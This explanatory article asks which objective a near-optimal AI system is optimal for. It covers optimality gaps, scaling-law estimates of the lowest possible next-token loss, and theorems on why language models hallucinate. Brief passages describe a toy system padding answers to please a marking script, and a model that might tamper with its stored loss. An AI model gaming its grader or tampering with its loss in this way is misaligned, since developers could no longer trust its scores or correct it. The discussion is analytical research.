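# Which objective a near-optimal AI system is optimal for: training loss, designer intent or learned goal

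## What "near-optimal" means and the three objectives it may refer to

An AI system is near-optimal when its score on some objective is close to the best achievable score. An objective is a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score. Calling a system near-optimal is therefore informative only if the objective is specified, and a system built by machine learning has at least three candidates. The training objective is the quantity, such as prediction error or reward, that developers choose and then adjust the system to improve. The designer intent is what the developers want from the system, whether or not training measures it. The learned goal is an outcome that the finished system may itself steer towards, and it can differ from both the training objective and the designer intent.

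A single product can be near-optimal for one of the three objectives but not for another. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It can be close to the best possible predictor of text and still be a poor source of true statements, because much of what people write is false.

### Predicting a system from its objective

People mostly care about a system's objective because they want to know what the system will do. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three ways a human opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could follow the program's instructions (the design stance) or trace the machine's electrical state using the laws of physics (the physical stance). The physical stance works in principle but is hopeless in practice, and by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even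 their designers to predict by following the program. The opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

The forecast rests on the assumption that the machine's design is optimal. Dennett said that "optimal" here is relative to a goal (or a weighted set of goals), to the constraints of the game, and to the machine's information, including any errors in it. A forecaster who gets any of these wrong will predict the wrong move. The forecast also fails if the goals and the information leave several moves equally good, or if the forecaster is too weak a player to find the best one.

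That last difficulty, which looks fatal for very strong machines, can be addressed by predicting outcomes instead of moves. Anyone who could predict every move of a champion could play like a champion, but predicting that the champion will probably win doesn't take the same skill. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could foresee that those moves would tend to win. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a passenger who cannot predict the turns a friend will take to the airport but confidently predicts that they will get there. The passenger would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route.

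A thought experiment in the Arbital entry shows what such predictions depend on. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The opponent therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but expects RandomBlue to play much worse. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strength that the opponent had overlooked, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The players differ only in how they choose moves, and only Deep Blue searches for moves that win. Knowing that a player was built to win is a reason to expect it to win only if the player is good at winning.

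So a forecaster needs some reason to think the system is near-optimal. Dennett gave the example of a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection had shaped them, one could expect them to do what helps them survive and reproduce. Training gives a similar but narrower reason in machine learning. It favours whatever raised the score the developers computed on the inputs they used. A high score on those inputs is not direct evidence that the system is near-optimal for what the developers hoped for, or on other inputs.

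The narrow version has some experimental support. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models from rewards alone and compared their decisions with several candidate policies, including one that plans to the final outcome and one that values only the next piece of information. Models rewarded for the outcome ended up closest to the long-range planner, and those rewarded step by step ended up closest to the one-step policy. A forecaster who knew the reward could therefore have chosen which ideal policy to use as a guide, although even the closest of a handful of candidates may still differ substantially from what the models do.

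Dennett also noticed that when someone acts unexpectedly, we first revise our view of what the person knew or wanted, and only much later doubt that the person is rational. The habit makes forecasts of this kind hard to refute, since an observer of an AI system can explain away any failed prediction by supposing a different goal. The observer can avoid this by fixing the objective in advance and measuring how far short of it the system falls.

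### The optimality gap

The measure is the optimality gap, the best achievable score minus the system's own score:

gap(f) = [highest S_D(g) for any g in F] − S_D(f)

Here f is the system, S is the objective, and F is the set of systems that count as possible alternatives. D is the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs come up and how often, and S_D(f) is the average score of f over those inputs. For a loss, where lower is better, the gap is the system's loss minus the lowest loss in F. The gap depends on f, S, D and F, and a toy example shows how much each matters.

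Suppose developers want a system to answer questions correctly. They cannot check every answer by hand, so they use a script that passes any answer of 300 words or more. Training rewards the system for each pass, and the finished system writes at length on every question. On a test of 100 questions, 98 of its answers pass and two fall a few words short. An expert who reads all 100 answers finds that 60 are correct. If a perfect 100 is possible on both counts, the system is 2 points below the optimum for passes and 40 points below it for correct answers.

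| What one compares | Gap in passes | Gap in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The long-winded system, as described | 2 | 40 |
| A terse system, right on 80, that never reaches 300 words | 100 | 20 |
| The long-winded system on 100 harder questions, right on 25 | 2 | 75 |
| The long-winded system against systems of its own size, the best of them right on 65 | 2 | 5 |

The columns differ because they measure different objectives, and the terse system reverses the ranking. Harder questions nearly double the gap in correct answers but don't change the gap in passes, because the script only counts words. The comparison in the last row is the one people most often leave out. With 60 right answers, the same system is 40 points short of a perfect score and 5 points short of the best a system its size can manage, so a critic can correctly cite the first figure and a defender the second.

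Gaps in different objectives are also measured in different units. Two points on a marking script and 0.02 units of prediction error both sound small, but comparing either with 40 wrong answers requires knowing how that measure relates to the number of wrong answers.

### A formula, a wish and a hypothesis

The training objective is a formula that a computer evaluates. For a language model in its first and longest phase of training, the formula is next-token loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Anyone who has the model and the text can compute it and get the same number. However, developers train chat products in several stages. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that each stage has its own objective, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the previous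 stage, and that the result is a blend of partly conflicting objectives. Anyone who claims that a chat model is near-optimal for "its training objective" therefore needs to specify the stage.

Maier and colleagues represent designer intent as a function that scores every candidate system by how well it does what the developer wanted, and they explain why nobody can write this function down. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases open. People disagree about what truthful or ethical behaviour is. Even one person's choices tend to be inconsistent in experiments, so no single scoring rule fits them. Any published gap to designer intent is therefore a gap to someone's measurement of it, such as the expert's count of 60 right answers. The expert may have made mistakes or had slightly different aims from the developers.

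A learned goal is a hypothesis about the trained system, and every version of that hypothesis may be false. The long-winded system might just have a habit of producing many words, without steering towards anything. Attributing a goal to a system is useful when it helps predict what the system will do in situations that training did not cover. Researchers disagree about which goals, if any, trained models have, and about whether they pursue the reward itself.

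The toy system's record fits at least two such hypotheses: it may be aiming for long answers ("be long") or for whatever the marker passes ("please the marker"). Both goals lead to the same behaviour on the test questions, so even a thousand more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them. The developers could distinguish them by replacing the marking script with one that passes only answers under 50 words, and stating the new rule in the instructions that come with each question. If the goal is length, the system will keep writing 300-word answers and none will pass, whereas if the goal is to please the marker, it will shorten its answers and nearly all will pass.

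The announcement matters because a system that steers towards passing will also keep writing at length if it cannot find out that the rule has changed. Under Dennett's condition about information, the experimenters have to know what the system has been told before they can infer anything about its goal from its behaviour.

The results so far are also consistent with what the developers hoped for. The system may be trying to answer correctly, writing at length because long answers seem thorough to it, and getting 40 wrong because it doesn't know enough. Changing the marker would not distinguish this goal from "be long", since a system that cares only about correctness has no reason to shorten its answers for a script. Distinguishing the two would require questions whose answers the system demonstrably knows, and on which padding to 300 words means adding something false. Each new test rules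 out some hypotheses and leaves others, because any record of behaviour fits many possible rewards. This problem becomes acute for anyone auditing a model for a hidden objective.

### Why a gap remains when the formula is right

Even if the developers had replaced the faulty marking script with a perfect one, which passed exactly the correct answers, the trained system would still fall short of the optimum. Maier and colleagues use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that a trained system attains the optimum of the objective on which developers trained it. They reject this assumption using a standard result from learning theory, which divides a system's excess loss into parts. An older version had two parts, and in 2007 Bottou and Bousquet added a third in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The three parts correspond to a limited model, limited data and imperfect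 optimisation.

Let L be the average loss over all the inputs that the system may meet in use. Four functions matter: the best of all possible functions (f\*), the best function that the chosen kind of network can represent (f_F), the network that fits the training data best (f_n), and the network that training actually delivers (f). The excess loss is then

L(f) − L(f\*) = [L(f) − L(f_n)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f_F) − L(f\*)]

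The last bracket is the approximation error, which arises because a network of a given size cannot represent every function. For example, a system with room for ten thousand facts cannot answer questions about a million.

The middle bracket is the estimation error, which comes from limited data. The function that fits a sample best is rarely the one that performs best across all cases. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from nature photographs. It came to associate foliage with insects, and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

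The first bracket is the optimisation error. It arises when training stops before reaching the best fit, because computing time runs out or the developers choose to stop.

Of these sources, limited data has the most to do with learned goals. A small network or a short training run makes the system fall short of the objective without changing it. A finite sample, as Maier and colleagues stress, changes the objective itself, because the computer minimises the average loss over the sample. A vast number of functions agree on the sample but disagree elsewhere, so a system can be near-optimal on every input anyone has checked and still have learned a rule nobody wanted, such as "foliage means insect".

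Maier and colleagues wrongly state that none of the three errors can be negative. This is true of approximation and estimation error, but not of optimisation error as they define it, because they measure it on all inputs rather than on the training data. A run that stops early may fit less of the noise in the sample, and so do better on new inputs than the exact best fit would. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure optimisation error on the training data, where no run can do better than the best fit, so the error cannot be negative. However, their three errors give an upper limit on the total rather than adding up to it exactly. The mistake does not affect the main argument, because the total cannot be negative under either definition.

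Developers often leave part of the gap open on purpose. Bottou and Bousquet showed that the three errors trade off against each other under a fixed budget. A larger family of networks lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes more computing time. More data lowers the estimation error but also takes more time. A looser optimisation saves time, which the developer can use to process more data. When computing time is scarce, the best plan can therefore be to optimise loosely. Of the methods they compared, those that adjust the model after each randomly chosen example were the worst at minimising the training loss but performed best on new data.

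Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are nonzero in practice, so a trained system almost surely misses its objective. They are right, and this refutes the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but a gap of one part in a million would refute it just as well as a gap of one half. Anyone who calls a system near-optimal already concedes that the gap is not zero. Whether the description is accurate depends on the size of the gap, which can only be determined by measurement.

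Their claim about designer intent matters more. They write that the gap to intent can "a priori be arbitrarily large" even when the system is near-optimal for its training loss, because a limit on one gap places no limit on the other. In the toy system, a 2-point gap in passes went with a 40-point gap in correct answers on one set of questions and a 75-point gap on another. "A priori" is an important qualification, because the argument establishes only that a small gap to intent isn't guaranteed. The gap may or may not be large in any particular system. A system trained on a better script might also have passed 98 questions out of 100 and been right on 95.

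Maier and colleagues mention, but set aside, a further problem with the definition of the gap, which is that a deployed system can change its own inputs. A recommendation service, for instance, alters what its users like, and therefore the choices on which it will later be scored. The distribution D then changes in response to the system, so a gap measured before release may not describe the system a year later.

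### Four meanings of "loss", and the case of GPT-3

Some of the confusion over objectives is verbal. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about it at length on web forums, and one proposal there separates four things that people mean by a "loss function":

- the calculations that a computer runs during training, which change the model;
- the mathematical function about which theorists prove theorems, defined over an idealised dataset;
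- a loss that "represents" or "is aligned with" a human goal, such as writing good novels;
- something that the trained system itself cares about, as when people say that a model wants to minimise its loss.

The proposal is to use "loss" only for the calculations and the mathematical function, and to stop talking of losses that represent goals. Someone who calls a loss "aligned with good novels" could mean that a system can reach a low loss only by producing a good novel, that only the text of good novels minimises the loss in an idealised problem, or that training on the loss will yield a model that writes good novels on request. The last claim can be false even when the other two are true.

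Saying that a model "wants low loss" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the model cares about the number stored in a particular place in a computer's memory, or about its predictions matching what happens. Only a model of the first kind would have a reason to tamper with the memory. In the terms used above, the calculations and the mathematical function are two forms of the training objective, and "representing" is a supposed relation between the training objective and intent. "Wanting low loss" could refer to several learned goals.

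Other researchers accepted most of this but defended the older habit of asking whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss, because training tends to correct such behaviour over time. They also thought that if a system was selected for low loss across a wide range of environments, there is at least some reason to expect low loss in the next one. One of them added, from experience rather than experiment, that a good way to predict a language model is to ask what the best continuation of a text would be, given what the model knows, and that many apparent errors make sense once the training data is examined more closely.

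A related exchange concerned the "base objective" of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. The obvious answer for GPT-3 is "predict the next word", but that leaves open which text the word belongs to. It could be typical internet text of 2019, or a random draw from the dataset OpenAI used, with each source weighted as OpenAI weighted it. The dataset reading is the most faithful to what OpenAI did, but a loss defined on a dataset has no value for a prompt outside it, so by definition GPT-3 could never do badly on a new prompt.

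One respondent agreed but saw no harm in this. There is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on a text it never saw, only about what signal it would have received. The respondent thought researchers would do better to ask what kind of model the developers wanted and why they expected their training to produce it. The person who had raised the question worried that developers might then tell themselves comforting stories, whereas a critic can at least point out where a written formula departs from human values. He also argued that anyone who expects a model to pursue exactly what it was trained on has to say which reading of the objective it will pursue, and must then admit that it could have ended up with one of the others.

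The exchange implies that a claim about the optimality gap has to specify the distribution. Suppose a prompt opens like a news report dated 2030. If the text was drawn from the internet of 2019, the best continuation is probably fiction or a forecast, because those are the pages from that year that carry such a date. If the text is a real report from 2030, the best continuation describes what actually happened. With the same output, a model could be near-optimal on the first reading and far from optimal on the second. Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing on held-out text from the same sources as the training data, which makes the loss well defined and easy to compute for text of that kind.

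## How close a pretrained language model comes to the lowest possible next-token loss

The description "near-optimal predictor of text" fits only a base model, a language model trained on next-token loss and not yet tuned to follow instructions or please users. How far such a model is from optimal is uncertain only because the lowest loss that any predictor could reach is unknown. A 2026 estimate puts the loss of the best model tested about 5% above that minimum, but the minimum is uncertain enough that the true figure could be 28% or close to zero.

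### The two parts of the loss

Suppose that after some stretch of text the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats on that word (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits). No predictor that uses only the preceding text can have a lower average loss, because that text doesn't determine which word comes next. A model that gives 50% to each word has an average loss of 0.69 nats, and the extra 0.08 nats come from its wrong probabilities.

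The same split works for any context. Let p(y) be the true probability that token y comes next, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Token y turns up with probability p(y) and then costs −log q(y), so the expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The log p(y) terms on the right cancel, which is why the two sides are equal. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, and the model does not appear in it. The second is the KL divergence from p to q, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average both sums over all contexts:

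next-token loss = irreducible loss + average KL divergence

The irreducible loss is the lowest next-token loss that any possible predictor could reach, and the average KL divergence is the optimality gap, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that minimum. The minimum depends on what the predictor sees. It would be zero for the person who wrote the text, because they know what comes next.

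### Why the floor can only be estimated

Computing the lowest possible loss directly would require the true next-token probabilities. To estimate how often "tea" follows a given context, one would need to see that context many times, but a passage of several hundred words almost never recurs with a different ending. Any model's loss on fresh text gives an upper bound on the lowest possible loss, apart from sampling error, because the KL divergence cannot be negative. There is no comparable lower bound, so researchers estimate the minimum by extrapolating from how loss falls as models grow.

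The best-known extrapolation comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained over 400 models and introduced one called Chinchilla. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only the floor E remains. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, repeated the fit and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They also worked out that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points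 when it should have summed them.

The correction makes Chinchilla itself appear closer to optimal. For its 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the original formula gives a gap of 0.23 nats per token and the corrected formula gives 0.16, so a software setting accounted for nearly a third of the apparent gap. In the corrected formula, about half of the remaining gap comes from the network's limited size and half from the limited data. Compared only with networks of its own size, Chinchilla would be about 0.08 nats per token from the best.

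### The best models against a fitted floor

These figures apply only to Chinchilla's text and tokens. For a current comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on 96 passages of English prose from an August 2026 web crawl, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model received at most 1,024 tokens of a passage, and the first 64 served only as context. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers divided each loss by the number of bytes (a byte is about one character of English).

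To estimate the floor, they used 28 sets of smaller models from five families, none with more than about 15 billion parameters. They assumed that the loss in every family falls towards the same floor as size increases, though at different rates, and found that a floor of 0.3173 nats per byte fitted best. They then tried other floors, refitting the rest of the formula each time, and kept those that fitted nearly as well, which gave a range of 0.2602 to 0.3519. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved a loss of 0.3337, so they lowered the upper end of the range to that number.

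The table shows each model's measured loss and how far it is above the best-fitting floor and the lowest floor, as a percentage of each floor. The two Pythia models are small research models with 14 million and 160 million parameters, and their losses are averages over several training runs.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Gap if the floor is 0.3173 | Gap if the floor is 0.2602 |
|---|---|---|---|
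| Pythia-14M | 0.9147 | 188% | 252% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.6575 | 107% | 153% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3952 | 25% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.3656 | 15% | 40% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.3527 | 11% | 36% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.3402 | 7% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.3337 | 5% | 28% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.0165 nats per byte above the best-fitting floor and 0.0735 above the lowest floor in the range. Its gap of zero at the top of the range is an assumption, because the researchers set the top equal to this model's loss. If Kimi-K2-Base had been the best model available, the same rule would have set the top at 0.3402 and given that model a possible gap of zero, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base shows that a lower loss was possible.

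The true floor may well be lower than the fitted one. The fit estimates where loss would stop falling as networks of these kinds grow, so it treats as irreducible any error that size alone does not reduce, such as error from limited training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that their range leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of passages and from chance differences between training runs. For a side analysis, they used an earlier extrapolation that put the floor on an older sample of web text at 0.4365 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.4174 on the same passages. Either the extrapolation was too high or the model had seen some of the passages in training, which would lower its loss on them without making it better at predicting new text.

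Even the ranking of models depends on the test. In a separate comparison with 512-byte contexts, Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682. The lowest possible loss on this test is at most 0.638, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base was at least about 7% above it, a bound that requires no extrapolation.

The gap can be expressed as a percentage of the floor or as the share of avoidable loss that has been eliminated. From Pythia-14M to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, avoidable loss fell by 97% if the best-fitting floor is right, and by 89% if the lowest one is. On this second measure, the best base models can fairly be called "near-optimal", but the evidence doesn't establish that they are within 5% of the lowest possible loss.

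### A floor that falls as the context grows

All these numbers apply to contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,800 characters. A predictor can ignore any extra text it sees, so more context can reduce the lowest possible loss but never raise it. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and concluded that uncertainty about the next letter levels off after about 100 characters of context. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length.

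Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On web text, the average loss per character was still falling at context lengths of about 10,000 characters, the longest they tried. A model's loss is an upper limit on the entropy, but a decline on real text shows that distant words help to predict the next one. They also counted pairs of characters in the raw text, without using a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart.

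The pattern was different for poems, where the loss was higher and seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether this is a property of poetry itself or whether the models had seen too little poetry to learn its longer patterns.

A floor estimated at 1,024 tokens therefore provides little evidence about how well the last chapter of a novel could be predicted from all the earlier ones. The gap may well be larger there. When Scheibner and colleagues followed one of the models through training, its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. If Hilberg's decline continued indefinitely, the floor per character would approach zero, and even a tiny fixed gap would eventually be many times the floor.

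### Better than people and still far from the floor

Language models predict text better than people do, but this does not by itself show that they are near-optimal. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29% of the time on average over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the models' lead may come from tokens that are fragments of words, which people find awkward. When the researchers counted only whole words, the lead shrank considerably but did not vanish.

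Training rewards a model for the probabilities it assigns, not just for a correct top guess. People cannot write down 50,000 probabilities for each token, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2 small. They rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%. The researchers used the ratios between such answers to estimate human loss, which was worse than GPT-2 small's. This estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people who predict well but state probabilities badly would look like poor predictors.

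It still improved on the figure in use at the time, which implied that people were better than GPT-3 at next-token prediction. That figure came from asking people to rate how human some sentences looked, then extrapolating a cubic curve far beyond the weak models it was fitted to.

People could write better than those small models and still predict worse, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor needs sensible probabilities for everything a stranger might have written. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' lead to memory. A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also keep everything earlier in the passage available, whereas readers forget. Oh and Linzen cite reading speed as evidence. Until about 2022, models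 with lower loss were also better at accounting for which words slow readers down. Since then the relationship has reversed, because newer models assign high probability to words that surprise people.

None of this shows that a model is near the floor. Pythia-160M is about the size of the model that beat every player, and its loss in the table is about twice the best-fitting floor. The comparison is loose because the models and texts differ, but a model can evidently predict better than any person and still have most of its possible improvement left.

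### What a small gap allows over a long passage

The Pythia tokeniser cut the August 2026 passages into tokens of about 4.7 bytes, so a gap of 0.0165 nats per byte is about 0.08 nats per token. That equals the loss added by predicting 50/50 between tea and coffee when the true probabilities are 70/30. The KL divergence for a whole passage is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which comes to about 8 nats for 100 tokens (some 75 words). Since e^8 is about 3,000, the model typically gives a real passage of that length about one three-thousandth of its true probability. Measured from the lowest floor, the gap is about 0.35 nats per token, or 35 nats over the same passage.

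Two models can both be 0.08 nats per token above the lowest possible loss and still generate text of very different quality. One hypothetical model treats every choice between two suitable words as 50/50 when writers would choose 70/30. It would use some words a little too often, but readers wouldn't notice. A second has the right probabilities except that, at each token, it has a 7.7% chance of producing something that no real text would contain at that point. It therefore gives each real token 92.3% of the correct probability, which raises its loss by −ln 0.923, or about 0.08 nats per token. Only about one in 3,000 of its 100-token passages would contain no such errors.

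Researchers cannot distinguish these two models by next-token loss, because they compute it on text written by people. The model always predicts the next token from a person's words, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when it generates a passage.

Real models have some of the second kind of error. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, note that sampling tokens from a model's own probabilities gives poor text, and they blame the many very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities are unreliable. The usual remedy is to allow only the most likely tokens at each step. This removes much of the nonsense but can make the text repetitive. It also changes the probabilities, so the measured loss no longer describes the system that produces the text.

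One might hope for a theorem that a small enough gap guarantees realistic output. Ahmed and Singh quote one, from Braverman and colleagues (2020), that compares a model's loss on real text, H(p, q), with its average loss on text that it generates itself, H(q). For a perfect model the two are equal. If the gap is at most ε nats per token over passages of T tokens from a vocabulary of M, then, after a slight adjustment that keeps every passage possible,

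|H(p, q) − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε))

With ε = 0.08, T = 100 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the right-hand side is about 4,400 nats. Even a model that chose every token uniformly at random would have only 1,082 nats of entropy over 100 tokens, so the theorem rules out no possible difference. To guarantee a difference of at most 15 nats, about a tenth of the irreducible loss of such a passage, the gap would have to be around a millionth of a nat per token. Ahmed and Singh point out that the bound is already uninformative when ε is about 1/T. They also write that the mismatch can grow without limit, but the theorem does not show this, because an upper limit this high leaves open whether generated text differs from real text.

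*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared 100 texts from each of four GPT models with human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg. The texts were between 35,000 and 600,000 characters long, and the study counted how often sequences of each length recurred within a text. The rate at which the variety of sequences grows with their length was stable on average in the human texts, but shifted systematically with model size in the generated texts. However, these were chat models, which OpenAI had tuned further after next-token training. The differences could come from that tuning or from how the texts were requested, so they do not measure how a base model's gap from the lowest possible loss affects its output.

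The case for near-optimality therefore holds only for base models, and only for their average loss on web prose like their training text. An average can hide large errors on rare inputs, and the gap to the lowest possible loss is probably wider on other kinds of text. When two models give different probabilities for the same token, at least one of them is wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and found that they could disagree several times as much on chess games, folk tunes, chemical notation and formal proofs as on web text.

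## Invented birthdays and misread ciphers as errors that next-token loss predicts

Chatbots often give wrong birthdays when users ask for them, and they decode simple ciphers more accurately when the hidden message is a likely piece of text. The people who build them want a chatbot to give the right birthday or admit that it doesn't know, and to decode a cipher correctly whatever the message is. Next-token loss predicts these errors better than the designers' intent does. Two groups of researchers have worked out why, one mainly by proof and the other mainly by experiment.

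### Why a base model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations.

The habit of inventing birthdays begins with the training loss. Suppose a web page gives an obscure person's birthday, which the model has never seen. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, on whichever date comes next. A second model might give 99% to "unknown" and spread the remaining 1% over the dates, for a loss of 10.5 nats. If such pages nearly always state a date, training favours the first model by 4.6 nats each time. But when the first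 model generates a sentence about this person, it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to using one system both to predict text and to generate it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard works well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this sort will nearly always make them up.

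### From writing true statements to recognising them

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing the writing of true statements with an easier task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now imagine a quiz, which they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take the quiz if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

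err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_quiz is the share of quiz items it misclassifies, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is at the threshold.

The quiz gives equal weight to errors and valid statements, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Suppose it accepts 10% of all the errors. Each of those has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates them more than 10% of the time. Suppose it also rejects 30% of the valid statements, weighted by how often they occur. A model that is calibrated at the threshold then generates statements with probabilities at or below it 30% of the time. Very few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one in this group has a probability of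 at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors, and adding the error rates from above and below the threshold gives the bound.

The obscure person's birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 falls below the 1/364 threshold on all of them, so it rejects every statement and misclassifies half the quiz. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

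### Why low loss makes the calibration term small

In everyday use, a calibrated forecaster is one whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. A small δ is a weaker requirement. δ is the difference between how often the training text contains statements that the model rates above the threshold and how often the model itself generates such statements. If the two figures are 60% and 50%, δ is 0.1.

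A model in that position could easily lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by 1.5 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. This would raise the 50% to 60% and reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per statement. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier. When δ is 0.1, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats. If δ is not zero, the loss is not at a minimum. Any network flexible enough to approximate such a simple correction should have learned it by the end of training.

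Calibration in this sense is far easier to achieve than near-optimality. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero but a very high loss. Near-optimality does guarantee approximate calibration, since a model whose loss is within 0.02 nats per statement of the lowest possible cannot have a δ above 0.1.

A perfect model would avoid the theorem's consequences. It would give every statement its true probability, so it would never generate an error if the training text contained none. It would also do almost perfectly on the quiz. A model that only writes "I don't know" would avoid errors too, as would one that recites random documents from its training data, but both are terrible predictors. The reciting model gives any new document a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite.

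Whether near-optimality predicts invented birthdays therefore depends on which optimum is meant. On each birthday it has never seen, a system that gives every date equal probability has a loss 5.9 nats higher than the perfect model's. No other system trained on the same text can do better than guess on those birthdays, because nothing else in the text bears on the date. A system close to the best that finite data allows will therefore make errors at a rate one can estimate in advance.

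### How many birthdays a model should get wrong

The estimate comes from a sampling problem that Alan Turing solved. In a random sample from a large collection, the share of draws whose item appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. Kalai and Vempala applied this to facts that follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

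The formal definition counts statements, not people. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays, with six about Einstein, two about a second person, and one each about two others. The rate is 20%, because two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, even though those people are half of the four. They matter because they indicate how many other people the text leaves out. The theorem does not imply that the model gets their birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them.

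"At least 20%" is also rounded, because the theorem subtracts three terms from the share of single mentions. One is δ, and another is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third shrinks slowly as the training text grows, from about 12 points for a million statements to 1.5 points for a hundred million. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum is therefore just under 8% in the first case and 18% in the second. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes very close to the 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

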